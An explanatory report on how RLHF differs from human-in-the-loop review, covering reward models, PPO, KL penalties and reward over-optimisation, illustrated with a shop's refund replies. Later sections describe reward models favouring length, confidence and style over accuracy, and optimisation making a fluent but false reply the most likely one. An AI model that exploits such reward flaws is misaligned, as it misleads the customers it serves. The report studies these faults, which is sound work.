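# How reinforcement learning from human feedback differs from human-in-the-loop validation

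## What the two terms mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Human-in-the-loop validation is a step in a workflow where a person checks a model's output and decides what happens to it. Both depend on human judgement, and people describe both as having a "human in the loop". RLHF changes the model and so affects every output it produces afterwards, while validation applies only to the output being checked and leaves the model unchanged.

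### Training a model and running it

A model here is a program that calculates an output from an input. For example, it might take a customer's message and produce a suggested reply. The result depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, treat it as the defining feature of machine learning that a model's parameters (for most purposes, another word for its weights) come from data and not from explicit programming. Current large language models, which write text, have billions or even trillions of parameters.

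Training changes a model's weights. A training program runs the model on many examples, measures how good the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to make better outputs more likely. Running the model to produce an output, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged. So if someone corrects a mistake in a finished output, the model is still as likely to make that mistake when it gets the same request the next day, unless somebody has retrained it or changed its instructions.

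Suppose an online shop receives several hundred refund requests a day and uses a language model to draft the replies. A customer asks for a refund because a kettle she bought six weeks ago arrived cracked. The shop accepts returns for thirty days but makes an exception for goods damaged on arrival. The model drafts a polite refusal that cites the thirty-day limit, even though the exception applies.

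RLHF takes place before this message arrives. People called labellers compare draft replies to sample requests and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts the labellers' preferences as a score. They then train the drafting model to write replies that score well, which changes its weights and therefore its replies to everyone. The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define. Bergmann's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* gives the example of humour, which is hard to define mathematically but easy for people to rate. Tact might be a similar goal for replies at the refund desk.

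In human-in-the-loop validation, a person checks a model's output before it is used. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a damaged kettle and the model drafts a refusal. Before the reply is sent, a reviewer sees that it overlooks the exception for damaged goods and rewrites it. The customer gets her refund, and the model's weights stay the same.

### Where "human in the loop" comes from

The loop in "human-in-the-loop" was originally a control engineering term for the path that carries information about a machine's behaviour back to whatever is steering it, so that the behaviour can be corrected. "Man in the Loop" (Smith, 1967), a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* written for NASA, treated the pilot as one component of such a loop. The pilot sees the gap between the vehicle's actual and intended states and moves the controls to close it. Smith described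 the pilot's behaviour with an equation that included a reaction delay, normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot's corrections, but by the 1960s autopilots kept aircraft stable and the pilot had become mainly a systems manager.

Writers on weapons adapted the phrase "human in the loop" to describe degrees of human control. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguishes in-the-loop weapons, which use force only on a human command, from on-the-loop weapons, which select and attack targets themselves while an operator watches and can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons act without any human input. The report quotes a US Air Force prediction that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

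In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" took on a meaning that has little to do with controlling a machine in action. Active learning, a long-standing technique, selects the examples a model is least certain about and sends them to people for labelling. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025), a paper on image analysis, classifies both active learning and preference-based reinforcement learning, the family that includes RLHF, as human-in-the-loop machine learning. By that usage, RLHF can correctly be called a human-in-the-loop method, since it depends on people's judgements.

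Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find all of these lineages in present-day AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent's user has to prevent unintended harm, a role inherited from aviation, and authorise consequential actions, a role that comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Developers can also use the user's interactions for further training, a long-standing practice in machine learning. Mitchell and colleagues' definition is therefore broad, covering giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data.

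Stryker, in *What is human-in-the-loop?*, an explainer from IBM, defines the term as active human participation in the operation, supervision or decision-making of an automated system. That definition is so wide that a writer can start by describing one activity and finish by describing another. Many of the benefits Stryker lists come from review: people catch errors before they cause harm, override a hiring recommendation that disadvantages some group, and record why they overturned a decision. But Stryker then explains how human-in-the-loop works with supervised learning (training on labelled examples), RLHF and active learning, which are all ways of training a model. None of them puts a person between an output and the people it affects, so none can deliver those benefits by itself. *Human in the loop*, a glossary entry for corporate treasurers, also mixes the two activities. It lists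 one role as labelling training data and the other as "validating or feeding back to the model", which combines checking an output with improving the system that made it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think this vagueness does harm because a supplier can use the phrase to imply a safeguard without showing that one exists. They accept that learning can be a real loop, because people's feedback goes back into the model and its next outputs prompt more feedback, but they point out that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. A deployed decision system usually has no comparable feedback. At the refund desk, the approved reply goes to the customer and nothing need come back. The word "loop" therefore describes RLHF fairly well, but the safeguard that the phrase implies is review. If the shop says its refund service has a "human in the loop", it may mean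 only that labellers compared some drafts last year.

### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) note that "human in the loop" currently covers both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who can, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They propose asking what would happen without the person, rather than where she stands in relation to a loop. They reserve "in the loop" for a person who acts as a gate, meaning that the process can't produce effective output without her contribution. A person is "on the loop" if she acts as a switch, able to stop or alter a process that by default finishes without her.

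The shop could set up its refund desk either way, holding each draft reply until a member of staff approves it or sending it automatically after ten minutes unless a supervisor cancels it. On an ordinary day the two arrangements could look much alike, with someone reading drafts and letting most of them through. If nobody came to work, no replies would go out under the first arrangement, but all of them would under the second.

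Baum and Laux note that an established scale of automation does not mark this break. At level 5, a computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but in their account the person's role changes in kind, from a gate (required approval) to a switch (time-limited veto).

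Descriptions of a system can leave it unclear whether it has a gate or a switch. Human Rights Watch discusses C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, which sounds like a gate. But Peter W. Singer, a specialist on military robotics, wrote that the operator really has only veto power and about half a second to use it. That would make it a switch, which few people could use well in so little time.

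Neither arrangement guarantees careful judgement. Baum and Laux still count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if the person routinely clicks "approve" without reading. A supervisor who has only a veto, but has the training and time to use it, may give better protection. The switch also has a problem, which Smith had already noticed in the cockpit. A pilot who must be ready to take over from an automatic control has to follow it the whole time, so the designers may as well make him an essential part of it.

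The taxonomy covers systems in operation. Baum and Laux set aside the design choices that developers make beforehand, so they have no category for labelling done to train a model, including the annotation in their own opening example. Their "anticipatory" role, for people who set limits before a system acts, does not include an RLHF labeller who compares drafts for a model not yet in use. Someone in that role must be shaping a live decision process, with a specific setting in view, and must be able to revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. The taxonomy comes closest to training in its treatment of people who review a system's logs every day or every week. Such a reviewer may trigger retraining, which corrects future outputs but not the ones already in the log.

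### Other meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, the word "validation" has a separate meaning and usually refers to data. Developers hold back some examples from training and use them to check how the model performs on new data. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 wrote the distinction between training and validation data into law. According to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", or weights. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and to tune its learning process and its other settings, such as how long training lasts. The Act also defines testing data, which are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

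Researchers do not use these categories consistently. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, examined 201 papers on algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. "Validation" meant only tuning in 118 of them (58.7%), testing the finished algorithm in 74 (36.8%), and both in nine. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this to ordinary speech and medical usage, in which validating something means confirming that it works. The confusion can make an algorithm seem better than it is, because results from the tuning stage tend to be better than results on fresh data from elsewhere. Cao and colleagues advise researchers to name the exact procedure they used instead of relying on "testing" or "validation" alone.

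Quality management defines validation differently, as confirmation by objective evidence that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST, the US standards agency, quotes this definition from the international standard ISO 9000:2015. The evidence from validation can support a release approval, which is a decision on whether a whole model version may go into use.

None of this requires anyone to look at the reply about the kettle. The shop might set aside 500 old refund requests, run the model on them, and find that 480 of the drafts follow its policy. If new requests resemble the old ones, it would then expect about one wrong draft in 25, but it would not know which drafts will be wrong. None of the 500 test drafts would go to a customer. In human-in-the-loop validation, a person checks a particular draft before it is sent.

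### Two questions

The activities that share these names differ in whether a human judgement changes the model's weights and whether it decides what happens to the output being judged. A judgement counts as changing the weights if it is used as training data, either directly or through the reward model.

| Judgement at the refund desk | Does it change the weights? | Does it decide what happens to this output? |
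|---|---|---|
| A labeller marks the better of two sample drafts for RLHF | Yes | No |
| A reviewer approves, edits or rejects a draft before it goes out | No | Yes |
| A supervisor cancels a draft within the ten-minute window | No | Yes |
| An analyst marks the model's drafts on 500 old requests | No | No |

The supervisor's "yes" holds only for the drafts the supervisor actually considers, because under a veto arrangement a draft that nobody reads in time goes out without any human judgement. The analyst's "no" in the first column holds even though a bad result may persuade the developers to change their settings and train again, because the model does not learn from the analyst's marks themselves.

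Wilson and colleagues recommend a similar check, which is to ask whether "human in the loop" refers to training or inference, to learning or decision-making, and, for decision-making, what evidence there is that the human has an effect. The first part of their check presents two alternatives, but a judgement can affect both the weights and the output, so this report asks about each separately. If the shop saves the reviewer's correction to the kettle reply and later trains the model on it, the correction decides what this customer receives today and changes the weights at the next training run. The reviewer may see no difference, since she reads the same draft and presses the same button whether or not the shop keeps a record for training.

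## From human rankings to a reward model

RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether a refund reply stays under 100 words or quotes the right order number, but not whether it answers what the customer was really asking.

Formulas meant to measure quality usually measure something related to it instead. Researchers who build summarising models have long used ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with people's choices between pairs of summaries. The scores matched those choices about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models trained only to imitate human writing. For the better summaries from models trained on human preferences, they matched about 50% of the time, which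 is no better than chance.

Developers can instead ask people to write good answers for a model to imitate. This helps, but good answers are slow and expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as politeness and tone rarely have one correct version to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so RLHF relies on comparisons.

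### From backflips to summaries

The method took its modern form in work on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. A designer would have to define success from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition might reward behaviour the designer didn't want. A person could judge every attempt instead, but reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, can need thousands of hours of attempts. So Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and trained a second model to predict how they would judge the rest.

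Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. A typical answer took three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the task's true scoring formula. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons per game gave mixed results. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no formula, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour.

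Labellers were asked to compare clips because people gave comparisons more consistently than absolute scores. One labeller may give a clip six out of ten and another may give it eight, even if both would pick the same clip from a pair.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language three years later. Their labellers read Reddit posts and chose the better of two summaries. Reading takes longer than watching a two-second clip, and the 64,832 comparisons in the dataset took thousands of hours of labellers' time. In an earlier project, labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers thought were poor. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers, who had set the criteria, agreed with each other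 on only 73%.

### Ranking answers for InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. The result was InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 language model. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers, choosing people who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they ranked answers as the researchers did.

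The labellers first wrote answers to prompts (the requests that a model receives). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produced a model whose answers were good enough to be worth comparing.

Labellers next ranked answers to about 33,000 further prompts. They had written roughly 6,600 of these prompts, and the rest came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's test page. For each prompt, a labeller saw four to nine answers. A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it selects each successive piece of text partly at random. The labeller gave each answer a quality rating from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed.

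The reward model learns from pairs of answers, so the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Suppose a labeller ranks four drafts of a refund reply in the order A, B, C, D. This gives six preferences: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. To get 36 preferences by judging separate pairs, a labeller would have to read 72 answers.

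However, 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 separate judgements. If the labeller misreads one of the nine answers, the mistake affects all eight pairs that contain that answer. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs and trained on them as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, matching its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

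The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so careful selection does not explain the agreement. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most of the comparisons, so it is unknown whether a second labeller would have chosen differently on those.

### The Bradley-Terry model

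A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The original layer produces probabilities for the next piece of text, while the replacement produces a single score, r, for a prompt and an answer together. The comparisons contain only choices, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices.

The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. An item twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, shows how this becomes a rule about scores. If the strength of A is e^r(A), the score can be any number, positive or negative, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

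P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a wider gap gives a probability closer to 0 or 1. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a labeller's choice. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeller actually chose:

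loss = −log(sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Suppose draft A tells the customer that the thirty-day limit doesn't apply to her cracked kettle and apologises for the damage. Draft B also grants the refund, but curtly. Our labeller chooses A, as an untrained labeller probably would. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the labeller had chosen B, whose predicted probability was 0.27, the loss would have been 1.31.

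| Score of the chosen draft minus score of the rejected one | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The training program adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs. This tends to raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones, and the pairs with the least accurate predictions have the strongest effect. The weights of the model that drafts the answers do not change at this stage.

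The gap between two drafts' scores reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better that draft is. If 100 labellers compared drafts A and B and 73 chose A, the gap with the lowest average loss would be about 1.0. A small improvement in wording can produce a wide gap if everyone notices it, while a serious mistake may produce none if half the labellers miss it.

A score also means little on its own. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero. A shop could not conclude from a score of 1.2 that a draft was fit to send.

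The basic rule also assumes that people almost never choose the worse answer when the other is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought people sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so they built in a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random.

Reward models trained this way predict people's choices moderately well. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Much higher accuracy was hardly possible, because the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

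### Preference data and reward models in 2026

The Bradley-Terry model is still in use. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model for generated images that was trained on about five million pairs. Visitors to Arena, a public site where people compare the outputs of different models, voted on the pairs, and the developers filtered out careless voters before training.

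Other developers pay for fewer, more careful judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 labellers. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Labellers for science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed software engineering experience. Labellers could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

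This dataset has a very high weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement, partly because of how the team cleaned the data. For each sample, they kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and dropped the sample if even those were far apart. This removes careless answers, but it can also remove the only correct one. If four people like a polite refusal and a fifth notices that the shop's exception for damaged goods applies, the fifth person's judgement is discarded.

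High-quality human comparisons are expensive. In *Preference Data*, Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small and reports that many new teams avoid the cost by using AI-generated comparisons. He adds that the mix of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is not publicly known.

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning that they are language models that write an assessment of two answers' strengths and weaknesses before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) scores each answer for helpfulness and ranks the two. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models handled unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry models did. The company continues to use generative reward models and to collect new human preferences. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it had a generative reward model score answers on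 several separate criteria and averaged the results.

A written explanation can make a verdict look better founded than it is. With only two answers, a model can often pick the right one for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model correctly chose the first for its clearer structure and stated that both were factually accurate. The human labeller had chosen the first because the second contained historical errors.

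Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found that even leading models gave a flawed critique with 20–30% of their correct verdicts. They measured this by having a language model compare each critique with the reasons written by HelpSteer3's labellers, so a valid point that the labeller hadn't thought of could count as a flaw. The best versions of the measure agreed with the researchers' own judgement on more than 90% of 49 hand-checked examples. The team then trained reward models to match the main points of the human critique as well as the final choice, and these did better than models trained on the choice alone. Because few datasets include written reasons, they also trained another model to estimate how good a critique was without a human one to compare it with.

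### What a reward model gets wrong

Some of a reward model's errors come from the people it learns from, who may disagree about what a good answer is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Developers also differ in how far they try to settle the meaning. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers in 2022 mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement, whereas OpenAI did select labellers for agreement when it developed InstructGPT.

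Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that labellers sometimes have no real preference to report. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and that small changes in wording can alter the answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These were hard questions about values, and they accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. The finding is more worrying when labellers judge whether a reply at the refund desk is tactful than when they judge whether it is readable.

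Labellers may also lack the time or knowledge to spot a mistake. Seven participants in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of people who run labelling projects, said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, adds that fatigue and the design of the labelling screen also affect judgements. A labeller who has never seen the shop's returns policy cannot know that a refusal citing the thirty-day limit is wrong. She may well choose the more courteous of two mistaken refusals, and the reward model will learn to give courteous replies higher scores.

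Labellers can see style more easily than accuracy, and reward models learn to favour it. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, and that labellers tend to reward answers that match the user's existing beliefs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold type and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a score.

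Developers know about the bias towards length, but correcting it can create a new one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers, short correct answers and padded versions of the correct answers. An older model favoured the padded versions. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove this bias, had the opposite one and could score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. All five also favoured confident answers. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A draft reply saying that the shop needed to check its policy might therefore score lower than one that confidently stated the wrong policy.

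Reward models are also less reliable on outputs unlike those the labellers saw. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training, before the system had learned to play. In the video game Pong, a system trained with the resulting reward model sometimes avoided losing points but didn't score any, repeating the same rally endlessly. Comparisons collected throughout training worked better because they covered new behaviour as it appeared.

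### What the labeller has not done

Labellers usually rank drafts that nobody is waiting for, though they may read four of them more carefully than a busy reviewer would read one. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers generated only for that purpose, even when a real customer had written the prompt, and the researchers took no prompts from customers' live products. The labellers could not see where an answer might be used. Early in the project they had to mark potentially harmful answers, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the output would be used. A reviewer at the refund desk, by contrast, can look up the order and the policy, and knows who will receive the reply.

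This separation has exceptions. Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better, so the person ranking the answers is also the person they are for. The user has already seen both answers when she chooses, so her choice cannot prevent either from reaching her.

The top-ranked answer may still be wrong. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often just better than the alternatives, and that every answer may be incorrect. InstructGPT's labellers were also told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when they produced the training data. If all four drafts about the kettle wrongly refuse the refund, the labeller can still rank them, and the most polite refusal comes first. Three of the six resulting pairs then train the reward model to score that refusal higher.

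The form for HelpSteer3-Preference let labellers answer that neither response was valid, much like a reviewer rejecting a draft. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA removed every sample in which at least one labeller had chosen that option, so they trained their reward models without those rejections.

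## Training the model against the reward model

A trained reward model can score a new draft within moments, so developers no longer need a labeller for each judgement. In the last stage of RLHF, they use these scores to change the weights of the model that writes the drafts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored every answer.

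### One training step

The stage begins with two identical copies of a model. One copy, the reference model, stays as it is while training changes the other. InstructGPT's copies were of the model that had already learned to imitate labellers' written answers. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The model in training receives a prompt, such as the message about the cracked kettle, and writes an answer.
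2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The training program deducts a KL penalty, which depends on how much likelier the answer is now than it was under the reference model.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that answers with a high remaining reward become more likely and answers with a low one become less likely.

For a single answer, the KL penalty is β × log(p / p_ref), where p is the answer's probability under the model in training, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and log is the natural logarithm. Developers choose β (beta) to set the penalty's weight. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and 0.4 under the model in training. The logarithm of 0.4 / 0.2 is 0.69, so with β at 1, the penalty reduces a reward of 2 to 1.31. If the answer had become less likely, the logarithm would be negative and the penalty would increase the reward.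 Answers of realistic length have tiny probabilities, but the penalty depends only on the ratio. Ouyang and colleagues calculated the penalty separately for each token (a word or part of a word), which adds up to the same total.

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p / p_ref) over the answers that the model in training produces. It is zero while the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

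average reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ reference model)

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Lambert points out in *Training Overview* that standard RLHF has no such chain. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the answer. At the refund desk, the episode ends with the draft. The customer never writes back to complain, so the only consequence of a wrong refusal is the score the reward model gives it.

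### Proximal policy optimisation

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to adjust the model's billions of weights towards this objective. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the algorithm in 2017. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training.

PPO first compares an answer's reward with the reward the current policy usually gets on that prompt, as predicted by a separate value model. If the kettle message usually gets 0.5 and this draft gets 1.2, the draft is 0.7 better than expected, and PPO makes its tokens more likely. If the draft got 0.1, PPO would make them less likely. Without this comparison, a mediocre answer to an easy prompt could be reinforced more than an excellent answer to a hard one.

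PPO also keeps each update small, hence "proximal". It makes several adjustments from the same batch of answers, which become less typical of the model as its weights change. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set proportion, often 20%, from its value in the model that wrote the batch, moving it further in the direction PPO was pushing it no longer improves the training objective. A long series of small updates could still carry the model far from where it started, and the KL penalty discourages that because its reference model never changes.

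PPO requires four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Several newer algorithms, including GRPO, RLOO and GSPO, don't use a value model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they instead estimate the expected reward from a group of answers to the same prompt. If four drafts about the kettle score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, so training favours the last draft and discourages the first.

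### The ideal solution

If PPO worked perfectly, the result would follow a simple formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the model that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to:

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model has three possible replies to the customer with the cracked kettle. The first correctly approves the refund in two curt words. The second politely promises that a colleague will check whether the exception for damaged goods applies. The third is warm and fluent, but it states that the shop makes no exceptions after thirty days, which is false. The labellers had never seen the returns policy, so the reward model gives the third reply the highest score. With β at 1, the probabilities change like this:

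| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt and correct | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Polite and cautious | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Fluent and false | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 2.79, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The false reply was the least likely of the three before training and is now the most likely. This change follows from the scores, not from an error in the optimisation.

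The KL penalty stops the model from giving the false third reply every time. Before training, the average reward is 0.7 and there is no penalty. The ideal solution has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves a total of 1.03. A model that always gave the third reply would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, and its total of 0.39 would be lower than the 0.7 before training.

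These probabilities depend on β. When β is 10, the false reply's probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, but the polite reply's hardly rises either. The false reply's probability reaches 0.80 when β is 0.5 and exceeds 0.999 when β is 0.1. The penalty limits good and bad changes alike because it measures only how far the model has moved.

Without a penalty, the best strategy is to put all the probability on whichever answer scores highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they argue that it would be a fault even if the reward perfectly matched what people want, since a language model should be able to produce varied text. In practice, it makes writing repetitive and less fluent, which researchers have seen in translation, summarisation and dialogue. Korbak and colleagues prefer to think of the whole procedure as updating a belief, where the reference model supplies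 the starting probabilities and the rewards act as evidence for or against each answer.

The formula multiplies by the reference probability, so an answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, but a rare answer can become far more likely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with two common answers, each with a probability of 0.49, and a third with a probability of 0.02. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks trustworthy on a typical sample, but it gives its highest score to the third answer, which is the least acceptable. Someone who checked a few dozen ordinary outputs might never see that answer, but strong optimisation would make it common.

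### InstructGPT's results

InstructGPT, long since replaced by better models, showed how much training on human preferences could change a language model. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had the examples.

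Some of this improvement came from imitating written answers, before any reinforcement learning, so Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with the model trained only to imitate. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. The second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of cases against 41%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so answers that labellers like are not always more truthful. Toxic output fell by about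 a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language, but tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from. The finished models still sometimes accepted false premises in questions or gave long, hedged answers to simple questions.

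### Over-optimisation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score. Early in training, answers that score higher are usually better. With enough further training, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, a problem called over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues added their KL penalty to reduce it.

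Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of judgements, because researchers need to know the true quality at many points in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

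They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each curve:

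best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a determines the early rise in the gold score, and b determines the later decline. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls back to 0 when d is 4. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

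Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus noise, with equal variance in each. Selecting high scores then partly selects for noise, so only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must be larger in the answers that optimisation favours. For example, if a reward model overrates confident language, its errors grow as training makes the answers more confident.

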